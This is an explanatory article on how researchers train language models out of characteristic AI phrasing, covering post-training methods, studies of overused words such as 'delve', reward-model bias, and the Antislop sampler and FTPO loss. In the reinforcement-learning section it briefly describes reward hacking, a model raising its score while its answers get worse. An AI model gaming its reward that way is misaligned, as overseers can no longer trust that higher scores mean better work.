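# Training language models to sound less machine-like by penalising characteristic AI phrasing

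## What does it mean to train a model to sound less like a machine?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent prose with recognisable habits. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from fiction, the character called Elara and the phrase "voice barely above a whisper". In essays and advertisements, the models often write that something is "not just" one thing but a grander one. Many readers now spot these habits immediately, and researchers have tried several ways of training models out of them. Some methods lower the probability of listed phrases. Others reward text that a classifier labels as human, or train on human writing and on people's choices between texts. All of these methods change how likely a model is to produce particular words.

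### From tokens to an assistant

A language model handles text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. According to Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a model's vocabulary usually contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The software then draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In Barolo's example, "participants" might have an 8 per cent probability of following "The study found that", "women" 6 per cent and "men" 5 per cent, while thousands of other tokens share the rest.

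These probabilities start out as raw scores called logits. A function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. Lowering one word's probability therefore always raises the probability of others. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example with the prompt "The dog chased" and a vocabulary of three words. Logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car" become probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. If training lowers the logit for "cat" to 1.0 and leaves the other two unchanged, "cat" drops to about 0.42, "ball" rises to the same figure and "car" rises to about 0.17.

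*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the software usually samples from the probabilities instead of always taking the top token, so less likely tokens still turn up. A verbal habit is therefore a matter of how often a phrase appears, and training can make the phrase rarer across thousands of texts without guaranteeing its absence from any one of them.

Developers first train a model on trillions of tokens of existing text. At each position, the model predicts the next token, and training adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which does little more than continue text. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" Post-training is the set of later stages that turn the base model into an assistant,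 or aligned model.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on example answers. Annotators wrote roughly 13,000 of these for OpenAI's early InstructGPT. Lambert shows that minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence between the examples and the model. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the average log ratio of the probabilities they assign to text drawn from one of them, and it is zero only when the distributions match. If people wrote the examples, SFT therefore reduces the model's divergence from human writing.

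Other stages use comparisons, in which annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose one. Developers then train a reward model, a language model altered to output a single score for an answer, so that its scores match the annotators' choices. In the standard version, the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. This probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, 73 per cent when answer 1 scores one point higher, and 88 per cent when it scores two points higher.

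Reinforcement learning puts the reward model to work. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

The second term is the KL penalty, which grows as the model drifts from its starting point. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to where it began and the less freely it can change to increase its reward. The penalty is needed because the reward is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective". A model can raise its score while its answers get no better or even get worse, which researchers call reward hacking. The penalty also makes it harder to change a model's style, because it discourages moving away from habits the starting model already has.

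Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. The training objective depends only on the gap between the two, so both probabilities can fall. Lambert notes that in practice they often do, with the rejected answer's falling further, and that the lost probability may go to text in neither answer.

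Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model token by token, whereas reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation (DPO) compare whole answers. The difference matters because some machine-like habits involve a single word and others show only over a paragraph.

### Two meanings of "slop"

People usually call machine-sounding text "slop", but they also use the word for low-quality content. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) traces the word to around 1400 and to Old English words for dung and slime. In the 2010s, users of forums such as 4chan used it as an insult for films and other culture they thought were lazily made, and people began applying it to AI images once image generators appeared. In June 2025 the Cambridge Dictionary added a sense covering very low-quality internet content, "especially when it is created by artificial intelligence". Merriam-Webster made "slop"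 its 2025 word of the year, with a similar definition (Fortune, 2025).

In the wide sense, "slop" means poor text, or poor output of any kind, and is hard to define. Kommers et al. (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, doubt that any formal boundary exists and instead offer typical features: surface competence with little substance, far less effort than the result would once have taken, and suitability for mass production. The last two concern how people make and spread text, so changing a model's phrasing would not affect them.

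Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) made the most careful attempt at measurement in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*. They asked 19 people from writing, journalism, linguistics, language technology and philosophy what makes text slop. The answers fell into three groups: how useful the information is, how accurate and unbiased it is, and style, including repetition, stock templates, incoherence and unsuitable tone. Three professional copy-editors then marked up news articles and short answers to search queries, and largely highlighted the same passages. But they agreed on whether a whole text was slop only about as often as chance would predict. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 between pairs of editors. κ tends to be low when one label is much rarer than the other, but a statistic that allows for this was still only 0.07 to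 0.21. Irrelevance was the strongest predictor of the slop label, followed by thin content and tone.

In the narrow sense, slop is the words, phrases and constructions that a model uses far more often than human writers do, so it can be measured by counting. Paech and colleagues generated 2,000 pieces of creative writing with Google's Gemma 3 12B and found the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as in human text. Two people who count the same pattern against the same human corpus will get the same number, which makes slop in this sense much easier to train against.

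Neither sense implies the other. A good story can have a heroine called Elara, and an article with no overused phrases can still recommend eating one small rock a day, advice close to a real AI-generated example that Shaib and colleagues quote.

### Four signals and one sentence

Training needs a score, or at least examples to imitate, and "sounds like a machine" is neither. Researchers use four substitutes: a list of overused phrases, a classifier's output, human preferences between texts, and distance from a body of human writing. These can disagree even about a short passage, such as this example from *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026): "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." The passage uses epanorthosis, an old rhetorical figure in which the speaker takes back a term and replaces it with another, often stronger one.

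**A phrase list.** The result depends on what the list holds. A list of fixed strings such as "voice barely above a whisper" lets the sentence through. A list that includes the general pattern catches it, and there is a case for including the pattern, since Paech and colleagues found "It's not X, it's Y" at up to 6.3 times the human rate in some models. But a pattern match takes no account of meaning. "This is not a cold. It is pneumonia" has the same shape and corrects a real mistake. Boggia tested a simple detector of "not X but Y" frames on Italian passages that two annotators had labelled by hand. In model text, 82 per cent of its matches were genuine cases of the figure. In human text the share was 17 per cent, because most of the matches were ordinary contrasts. (The annotators themselves agreed only modestly, so neither figure is exact.)

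**Classifier score.** An AI-text detector estimates from the text alone whether a machine wrote it. An eleven-word sentence gives it very little evidence, and a human copywriter could easily have written this one. Boggia suspects that models picked up the construction partly from advertising copy and motivational posts, though nobody has measured this. Boggia's rule of thumb is that three or more such constructions in a short passage strongly suggest generated text but don't prove it. The same sentence might therefore change the detector's result for one page but not for another.

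If the model is trained on human preferences, annotators compare the sentence with an alternative, perhaps a plain statement of what the course teaches, and they may well prefer it. Boggia argues that annotators favour answers that sound confident and incisive, as an upward correction does, but admits that this extrapolates from research on single words. Someone who had already read dozens of such slogans that week would probably choose differently. Comparing two texts doesn't obviously capture that fatigue, so preference data could reward a habit that readers dislike when they see it often.

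Developers often save money by replacing the human readers with an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares texts. Shaib and colleagues tested three models current in 2025, including GPT-5, on the copy-editors' task. The models labelled 3 to 8 per cent of texts as slop, while the humans had labelled about a third. Agreement between the models and the humans was no better than chance. The editors also agreed little with one another, so some of the models' failure may be due to the question itself.

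**Distance from human writing.** This signal is a rate, so it applies only to a body of text, and someone has to choose the human writing to compare it with. Boggia counted emphatic corrections per 10,000 words in several genres, comparing human texts with the output of three Claude models. The models used 33.5 in speeches, compared with 14.9 for humans, but only 1.3 in informal answers to questions, compared with 8.2 for humans. Matching the human rates would therefore require fewer of these corrections in the models' speeches and about six times as many in their answers. Boggia had no human baseline for promotional text, the genre of the course sentence. These results are only a first indication, because the human speeches date from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the seven genres tested.

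The sentence could thus match a phrase list, get an inconclusive score from a detector and be preferred to plainer text, while its distance from human advertising stays unknown. These differences matter in practice because each signal can be used in training. A list can guide which logits to lower, a classifier can supply the reward in reinforcement learning, preferences can be used to train a reward model or for DPO, and human writing can serve as SFT data. A model trained against the list would write the course sentence less often, but the same model might write it more often if trained on the preferences of annotators who like confident phrasing.

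### Three aims

The choice of signal depends on the aim, and people who want models to sound less like machines may have any of three aims.

Training a model to sound less like a machine can mean training it to write better, so that readers find its text clearer, more accurate, more relevant or more enjoyable. Human writing does not always have these qualities. For example, Shaib and colleagues include a human-written news article in which annotators marked several indicators of slop.

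It can also mean writing closer to the human average. Boggia argues for matching the human rate, the frequency with which human writers use a construction in a given genre. On this view, eliminating the "not X but Y" frame would also be a failure, because a correction often conveys the reasoning in an argument, and prose with no corrections is also unlike human prose. But both excellent and terrible stylists may differ greatly from the human average.

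The last is writing that nobody identifies as AI. Success depends on who or what is judging the text as well as on the text itself, and a new detector can suddenly catch writing that used to pass. A dull or false article can also pass for human work. A reader may admire a text while knowing that a model wrote it, and a watermark (a statistical pattern that a secret key can reveal) may identify the source of a text however well it reads.

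Experiments are needed to show whether achieving one of these aims also achieves the others. There is some reason to expect that it does, because a worn-out phrase can irritate readers, appear more often than in human writing and help a detector identify the text, so removing it would help on all three counts. But training improves the particular score it is given, and each of the four signals captures only part of what people want from prose. If the aims do coincide, a lower phrase count would benefit readers; otherwise, developers could produce text that is harder to recognise as machine-written but no better to read.

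## Why do models trained on human writing develop a style of their own?

A base model learns to predict human text, so if training worked perfectly it would use each word about as often as it appears in the training data. Assistants don't match those frequencies. One explanation is that post-training pushes the model towards a narrow range of answers. Another is that the habits come from pretraining, either because the data contains them or because the model learns the data imperfectly. The most direct test is to compare a base model with the aligned model made from it.

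### The same openings, continued three ways

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) made this comparison using the openings of 500 human-written texts, 100 each from scientific abstracts, short stories, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles. Each opening had three continuations: the human author's own, one from a base model and one from its aligned counterpart. The model pairs came from families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The researchers included a model's continuation only if its length was within 20 per cent of the human one, because longer texts give detectors more evidence.

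The researchers first measured overlap with a corpus of roughly 600 billion tokens, almost all written before 2023. For each word in a continuation, they found the longest run of words starting there that also occurs somewhere in the corpus, and then averaged the lengths of these runs. The average fell from human to base to aligned text in every genre:

| Genre | Human | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
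| Scientific abstracts | 12.2 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| Short stories | 10.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| College essays | 10.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| News articles | 11.7 | 7.8 | 5.3 |

A stricter measure, the share of words inside matching runs of at least ten words, produced the same ranking. In short stories, the share was 68 per cent for human text, 26 per cent for base text and 12 per cent for aligned text.

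The score drops more from human to base text than from base to aligned text in all five genres, but this may overstate the effect of pretraining. The corpus includes the sources of some of the human texts, such as Reddit and the website that published the essays, so some human continuations probably matched copies of themselves. The comparison between base and aligned text is fairer, though a base model could still raise its score by reproducing memorised passages.

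AI-text detectors showed a much larger difference. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 98.5 per cent of the aligned continuations but only 9.2 per cent of those from base models, which have had no post-training. GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 84.5 and 2.9 per cent. Detector companies may train their products mainly on the output of assistants, since those are the models people use, so the low rates for base text don't prove that it closely resembles human text.

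Six of the seven detectors flagged aligned text more often than base text, and Fast-DetectGPT was the exception. Anand and colleagues attribute this to its frequent false alarms on human writing, but in their accuracy test it did better overall than Binoculars, which did show the difference. Pangram was 98 per cent accurate on average at telling human from aligned text, but only 60 per cent on scientific abstracts. In opinion pieces, aligned text overlapped with the corpus only slightly less than base text did.

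A more serious complication is that the two groups of models received different prompts. The base models continued an opening, whereas the aligned models received the opening along with an instruction, such as to write a news article on a given subject. When the researchers gave three pairs of models the same plain opening, the aligned models' detection rates were still higher, by 90 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B, 51 for Llama 3.1 8B and 31 for Qwen2.5 7B. The prompt format explains part of the gap, and perhaps most of it for the Qwen model. The researchers also used an LLM judge to remove garbled base continuations, so the results describe only the base models' more coherent writing.

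Even at their best, the base models wrote worse than the aligned ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, as judge, preferred the aligned continuation in 94 per cent of comparisons for fluency and 97 per cent for relevance. One of the researchers rated 20 such pairs without knowing which model wrote which, and also scored the aligned versions higher. Part of the style corresponds to a direction in the aligned model's internal activations that can be removed, although this makes the text somewhat less fluent and relevant.

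Base models also write more like people according to linguistic measures that don't depend on detectors. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) used a set of lexical, grammatical and rhetorical features developed by the linguist Douglas Biber, and found that instruction-tuned models differ more from human writing than base models do. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human English overall.

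An aligned model starts from its base model's parameters, so any difference in how the two write when given the same prompts must come from post-training. Measurements of this difference show that post-training causes much of the recognisable style, at least in open models with public base versions. It is harder to say which part of post-training is responsible.

### The case of "delve"

Many people blame the style on the annotators whose choices train the reward model. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) examined this idea and several others. They identified 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscores", that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than scientists did and that became much more common in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious scientific reason. "Delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words.

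Juzek and Ward tested whether the words are simply common in the training data. OpenAI doesn't publish that data, so they checked likely components, including Wikipedia, news and scientific abstracts, and found the words at far lower rates than in ChatGPT's abstracts. They also tested a popular theory that the words come from the English of countries where AI companies hire annotators, such as Nigeria. They found no variety of English in which the words were especially frequent, but most of their samples had only about a million words, which is very little for studying rare words.

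To test whether architecture plays a part, Juzek and Ward compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, which share the same design. They measured per-word entropy, or how uncertain each model's predictions were, on human abstracts and on ChatGPT's rewritten versions. The base model scored about the same on both, at 1.62 and 1.63. The chat model scored 1.05 on the human abstracts and 0.89 on ChatGPT's. This suggests that post-training, not architecture, makes text like ChatGPT's more predictable to a model. But the measure covers whole abstracts, so the 21 words may have little to do with the difference. Juzek and Ward did not rule out training data or model design, and still suspected that both play some part.

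They then asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words. Participants showed no significant preference overall, but when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they preferred the version without it. Some participants had probably learned to associate "delve" with ChatGPT.

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), a larger and better designed follow-up study, had the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 abstracts from their midpoints. "Underscore" rose 29-fold, from 4.3 occurrences per million words in the base model's text to 124.9 in the aligned model's. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4, although the lower figure represents only one or two occurrences. The aligned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of those words were also more frequent in its text than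 in the original second halves of the abstracts.

Next, the researchers made 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length and content. One abstract in each pair contained many of these words and the other contained few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, from countries where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire annotators there, and asked them to choose between the versions. After careless participants were excluded, the rest had chosen the version with more of the words in 52.4 per cent of 4,039 comparisons. The figure was 54.5 per cent for pairs without "nuanced" and 46.6 per cent for pairs with it, though the researchers noticed this split only afterwards.

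The experiment did not test "delve" itself, because Juzek and Ward removed every abstract containing one of the 21 best-known AI words. Other features of the text, such as sentence patterns, may have varied along with the vocabulary. If annotators do like these words, the reason is still unknown. It could be their age, where they live or the job itself, since someone skimming an unfamiliar abstract may take impressive vocabulary as a sign of quality.

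Juzek and Ward measured the rise in word use between the two models and the slight preference among participants, but they inferred that annotators' preferences caused the rise. They had no access to Meta's preference data, and they did not train a model on their participants' choices to see whether the words became more common. They consider human feedback the most plausible cause because nobody had linked the other differences between the two Llama models to overused words, but this is a weak reason to rule out instruction tuning, which is one of those differences.

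### From a slight preference to a strong habit

A preference of 52.4 per cent may seem too small to explain a 29-fold increase. But training can greatly magnify a small preference. By the reward model formula given earlier, 52.4 per cent corresponds to a difference in score of ln(0.524 / 0.476), or about 0.096. The model that maximises average reward minus the KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

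starting probability × e^(reward / β)

If β is 0.1, a difference of 0.096 raises the odds of the preferred version over the other to about 2.6 times what they were before training. If β is 0.02, the factor is about 120. Real training rarely reaches this optimum, and the abstracts differed in several words at once, so the calculation doesn't predict how often any one word will appear. It does show that a preference only slightly stronger than chance could produce a strong habit when the penalty is weak.

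The reward model can also exaggerate annotators' preferences before reinforcement learning begins. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied 2,500 comparisons from a dataset behind many open reward models. When only one of two answers used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. In test pairs designed to differ mainly in formatting, automated judges chose the one with a list 89.5 per cent of the time.

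These two figures come from different texts, however, and people who judged the test pairs agreed with the reward models about lists roughly 85 per cent of the time. The evidence of exaggeration is stronger for jargon and vagueness. On test pairs for those features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time, even though annotators in the training data had chosen the answer with jargon only 54.4 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning also greatly amplified a slight preference for longer answers in the comparison data, according to earlier research that *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews.

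If training towards a reward model produces the style, reward models should score text from aligned models above human text. Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) found this in *ReMoDetect* when they scored stories by people and by GPT-4 with an existing reward model that they had not trained for detection. A randomly chosen GPT-4 story had a 92.8 per cent chance of outscoring a randomly chosen human one (the AUROC). Three other reward models also scored machine-written stories higher.

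The average for GPT-4 fell to 79 per cent when the researchers added news and biomedical text. Scores for human and machine text overlapped more in biomedical writing, possibly because alignment training concentrates on everyday subjects. These reward models often don't give human writing their highest scores, so training a model to maximise those scores may move it away from human writing.

This is still a correlation, because Lee and colleagues did not vary how much reward training GPT-4 received. Reward models might favour a polished style that models had already acquired during SFT. One of Lee and colleagues' results supports this possibility by showing that a model can have a recognisable style without preference training. After further training their reward model to recognise machine text, they tested it on a version of OLMo 7B that had gone through SFT but no preference training. It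 distinguished this model's text from human text with an AUROC of 94 to 99 per cent, depending on the genre.

### Example answers written by other models

SFT should bring a model closer to human writing when people wrote the example answers, but developers often use answers from another model. *SCAR* (2024) compared human and model answers and found that those from GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to share a structure, with bullet points and similar transitional phrases, while the human answers varied more. Training on such model answers would pass these habits on, even if no annotator preferred them.

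Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, followed Meta's original Llama 7B through both stages on two tasks. The first task was following instructions. An OpenAI model wrote the SFT examples for it, and language models imitating human annotators supplied the preferences. The second task was answering questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, many of them about programming. The win rate below is the share of answers that a judge based on GPT-4 preferred to those of a stronger model. The detector figures are AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

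| Measure | Base | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, instructions | 1.1% | 9.4% | 20.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, instructions | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| GPTZero, instructions | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, Stack Exchange | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GPTZero, Stack Exchange | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

On the instruction task, both stages improved the judge's view of the answers and made them easier to detect. The answers also became longer and more repetitive, and the proportion of distinct word sequences fell from 0.42 to 0.24 and then to 0.18. Xu and Zubiaga suggest that training favours certain patterns, which detectors then pick up.

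Length could explain much of this. Both detectors generally did better on longer answers, and longer texts repeat more word sequences. The human texts in the detection test were also biomedical answers by experts, so they differ from replies to everyday instructions in subject as well as authorship. On Stack Exchange questions, reinforcement learning made the answers harder to detect than after SFT and slightly less similar to the reference answers. Preference training therefore both improved quality and made text easier to detect on only one of the two tasks.

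Comparisons between training stages in newer models are also inconclusive. Anand and colleagues found the clearest signature after SFT in the Tulu 3 models, but in OLMo 3 the later stages contributed more in some genres.

### What comes from pretraining

Base models also write differently from people. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (2024) found that models used more pronouns, numbers and symbols than journalists did, and wrote shorter sentences. According to *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026), these were all base models, so post-training can't be the cause. The same paper describes earlier research in which human writers differed more from one another than from any of the models, as if each model were an average writer. Someone who reads a lot of such prose might learn to recognise it by its sameness, even if no single sentence looked odd.

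The new results in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* suggest that post-training makes this worse. Recent instruction-tuned models used a narrower range of grammar, and especially of vocabulary, than older base models, while *New York Times* articles changed little between the same two periods. But the recent models also differ from the older ones in size, data and design.

Post-training can even remove a habit supposedly typical of AI writing. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) argues that models learn to use em dashes from training data full of Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and other formatting. In its test, the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B wrote on ten essay topics. The base model used four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the aligned model used none in 9,241. Four dashes are too few to show where the habit comes from, but the result counts against the idea that post-training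 always adds it.

Boggia's suggestion that "not X but Y" came from advertising copy and motivational posts is also a claim about pretraining. Researchers could test it by counting the construction in an open model's training data and checking whether the base model already overuses it.

Recent base models are also a less reliable baseline than older ones, because the web now contains a lot of text written by assistants. davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, did well on a measure where most others failed. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* notes that it was the last model in the comparison not trained on text from earlier language models. If newer base models have picked up habits from earlier assistants, comparing a base model with its aligned version will underestimate how much of the style began in post-training.

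Assistants differ from one another in style. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found that reviews by six recent models fell into separate clusters, with GPT-5.2, DeepSeek 3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast among those further from human reviews. Developers train on broadly similar web text, so these differences probably reflect their choices in post-training or data selection. To find out which choices matter, researchers would have to train several versions of one base model and change a single ingredient each time, such as who writes the SFT examples, who annotates, or how strong the KL penalty is. None of these studies did this, so how much annotators, reward models and model-written examples each contribute can only be inferred.

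## How can training make particular words and phrases less likely?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes a phrase less likely only indirectly, by making other text more likely. To make a particular phrase rarer, a developer needs a training objective that penalises it directly. Researchers proposed one in 2019, before chatbots had a recognisable style, to stop language models from repeating themselves.

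### Unlikelihood training

Early language models often got stuck. One that had to continue a sentence about the languages in a song wrote "Portuguese" dozens of times in a row. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed the usual next-token objective, which has no term aimed at bad tokens. They added such a term, so that the loss at each position became

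−log p(correct token) − α × (sum of log(1 − p(c)) over the discouraged tokens c)

The first part is the ordinary next-token training loss. The second part is zero when a discouraged token has zero probability and rises steeply as that probability approaches one. With α = 1, a discouraged token adds 0.05 to the loss at a probability of 0.05, 0.69 at 0.5 and 2.30 at 0.9.

Welleck and colleagues chose the tokens to penalise in two ways. In the token-level version, the model reads human text, and training penalises every token that has already occurred in the passage, except the correct next token. In the sequence-level version, the model writes its own continuation, and training penalises every token in a repeated run of words. The sequence-level version targets a model's bad habits better, because they appear in its own writing and seldom in the human text it learns from.

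They tested both on a model trained on Wikipedia articles. When the software always took the most probable token, 44.2 per cent of the four-word sequences in the ordinary model's continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6 per cent in human text. Training with both versions reduced this to 5.8 per cent. Under beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and returns the most probable, the share of repeats fell from 52.3 to 1.3 per cent. The model still predicted the next word of human text correctly 39.5 per cent of the time, the same as before. Crowdworkers found its continuations more natural than the ordinary model's in 82 per cent of comparisons. With token-level training alone, they preferred the trained model's continuations in 57 per cent, which was not a statistically significant difference.

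Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied the same penalty to vocabulary. Chatbots then tended to overuse common words, so Li and colleagues penalised each overused word in proportion to

p(model) × log(p(model) / p(human))

where p(model) is the word's share of the model's recent output and p(human) is its share of human text. The penalty disappears once the model uses the word as often as people do. In a chatbot fine-tuned on short conversations, the share of very common words fell by 9 percentage points, to the human rate, and the share of rare words rose by 3 points. People who compared its conversations with those of the original chatbot significantly preferred it as a partner for a long conversation.

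### Measuring overuse

Antislop, which Paech and colleagues presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, also starts from a comparison with human text. For each word or short phrase, it computes an over-representation ratio:

ratio = frequency in the model's text / frequency in human text

A ratio of 1 means the model uses a word or phrase as often as people do. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, the ratio was 85,513 for "Elara", as mentioned earlier, and 1,192 for "heart hammered ribs". The second phrase has gaps because the software removes very common words, such as "her" and "against", before counting.

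The ratio doesn't account for how often a reader will meet the word. Suppose a name makes up one in 10,000 of a model's words, which is 85,513 times the human rate, while an everyday word makes up 2 per cent of the model's text and 1 per cent of human text. The ratio ranks the name far higher, but Li and colleagues' formula gives the everyday word more weight, at 0.0139 compared with 0.0011 for the name. The ratio probably suits Antislop's purpose better, since readers notice a recurring strange name more easily than an overused "the". But a ratio may also be very high because the word is almost absent from the human sample.

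The human sample therefore matters. For single words, Paech and colleagues used an existing table of word frequencies. For phrases, they counted occurrences in stories from Reddit and out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg. A phrase that never occurs there has no ratio, because its human frequency is zero, so the software gives such phrases a separate quota. With its published settings, a list of 2,000 patterns has 1,000 words, 500 two-word phrases and 500 three-word phrases, of which 480 don't occur in the human sample.

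Models from different companies share much of this vocabulary. Paech and colleagues profiled 67 models, and "flickered" was among the 120 most over-represented words for all but one of them. "Voice barely whisper" was among the top 40 three-word phrases for about two-thirds of the models. The prompts also influence the lists. "Containment" and "addendum" made the top 120 for roughly three-quarters of the models, but they look more like the vocabulary of particular story prompts than a general habit.

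### Why banning tokens fails

The simplest method is to set the logit of an unwanted token so low that the software never picks it. This can work for a word that is a single token, but many patterns are longer. To block "voice barely above a whisper", a token ban would have to remove at least one of those five words from everything the model writes. Names cause a similar problem, because a model's vocabulary may split "Elara" into pieces that also occur in other words. As the list grows, the bans remove more ordinary English. In Paech and colleagues' tests, token banning became unusable with a list of 2,000 patterns.

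The Antislop sampler instead acts only after a complete banned pattern has appeared. It returns to the pattern's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again from the candidates stored for that position. The model continues from the new token, so the rest of the sentence can fit the replacement. The words "voice" and "whisper" remain available outside the banned pattern.

A setting called ban strength, *s*, controls how far the probability falls:

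new probability = old probability × 10^(−10*s*)

A strength of 1 divides the probability by ten billion, which is effectively a complete ban. Lower values give a soft ban, which still lets a word through when the model has no good alternative. Paech and colleagues give the example of a user asking for an essay on tapestry weaving while "tapestry" is on the list. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", only 0.0005. A strength of 0.2 cuts "Tapestry" to 0.0099. The software also discards any candidate less than a tenth as probable as the leading one, so it eliminates "Mural" and keeps "Tapestry". The sampler then ignores this occurrence so that it doesn't go back to it forever. A strength of 0.4 would cut "Tapestry" to about 0.0001, making "Mural" five times as likely as "Tapestry".

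In their tests, however, a value of 0.4 gave the best balance. It suppressed about 90 per cent of the listed patterns in ordinary stories but allowed them when the prompt asked for a story that used a given phrase exactly three times. The tapestry example shows that the outcome for any one word still depends on how strong the alternatives are.

The sampler can also ban a sentence pattern, which the user describes with a regular expression, a formula for matching text. A set of these expressions for "It's not X, it's Y" reduced the pattern's rate to zero in text from Qwen3 4B, a small Alibaba model. Such expressions are awkward to write. One that Paech and colleagues published contains dozens of hand-picked exceptions for words that tend to follow "it's" in sentences that shouldn't be banned.

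The main drawback is speed, because the model has to write many passages more than once. The sampler reduced output speed by 69 per cent with 1,000 patterns and by 96 per cent with 8,000, so the same text took about three times and 25 times as long, respectively. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures, since most users would need far fewer patterns. Even so, anyone who runs a model at scale has a good reason to train the patterns out once instead of correcting them in every text.

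### From bans to training examples

The sampler's corrections can serve as training data. *Auto-Antislop*, Paech's documentation for the software, describes a two-pass process. In the first pass, the model answers 1,000 to 2,000 writing prompts with no bans, and the software compiles the list. In the second, the model answers the same prompts with the sampler switched on.

Each ban in the second pass produces one training example, which contains the text before the banned pattern, the pattern's first token as the rejected token, and several plausible alternatives from the model's predictions for the same position. If there is no plausible alternative, the software discards the example. This tends to remove cases like the tapestry essay from the training set, so the model doesn't learn to avoid a word in contexts that require it.

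The software thins out the examples so that a few favourite phrases don't dominate them. Its published settings also require at least four alternatives per example, because a single alternative could become the next overused word.

### How FTPO works

Paech and colleagues designed Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) to train on these examples. It trains the model only at the last position of each example, where the rejected token would have appeared. The loss has three parts. The first raises the logits of the alternatives above that of the rejected token, the second keeps all these tokens' logits loosely near their original values, and the third keeps the logits of the rest of the vocabulary closer to their original values.

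**The preference loss.** For each alternative, let Δ be its logit minus the rejected token's logit, and let *m* be the margin by which the alternative should win. The loss for that alternative is

ln(1 + e^(*m* − Δ))

and its weight is (*m* − Δ) / *m*, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The preference loss is the weighted average over the alternatives. An alternative that has reached the margin gets a weight of zero and no longer affects training.

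Suppose the margin has its default value of 2, and a model is about to write "whispered" where "said" or "replied" would also work. The table gives the logits before and after a training update, and the probabilities if these were the only three candidates.

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "whispered" (rejected) | 6.0 | 57% | 4.0 | 6% |
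| "said" | 5.5 | 35% | 6.5 | 77% |
| "replied" | 4.0 | 8% | 5.0 | 17% |

Before the update, "said" trails by 0.5 and "replied" by 2.0. Their losses are ln(1 + e^2.5), or 2.58, and ln(1 + e^4), or 4.02. Both have the full weight of 1, so the preference loss is their average, 3.30. After the update, "said" leads by 2.5, which is more than the margin, so it is left out of the average. "Replied" leads by only 1.0, so its loss is ln(1 + e^1), or 1.31. Its weight has fallen to 0.5, but the weight cancels out because "replied" is the only alternative left, so the preference loss is also 1.31.

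An alternative whose logit is 2 higher than the rejected token's is e^2, or about 7.4, times as probable. If four alternatives all had exactly that lead, the rejected token would keep about 3 per cent of the five tokens' combined probability. FTPO is thus designed to make the word rare in that context but still possible.

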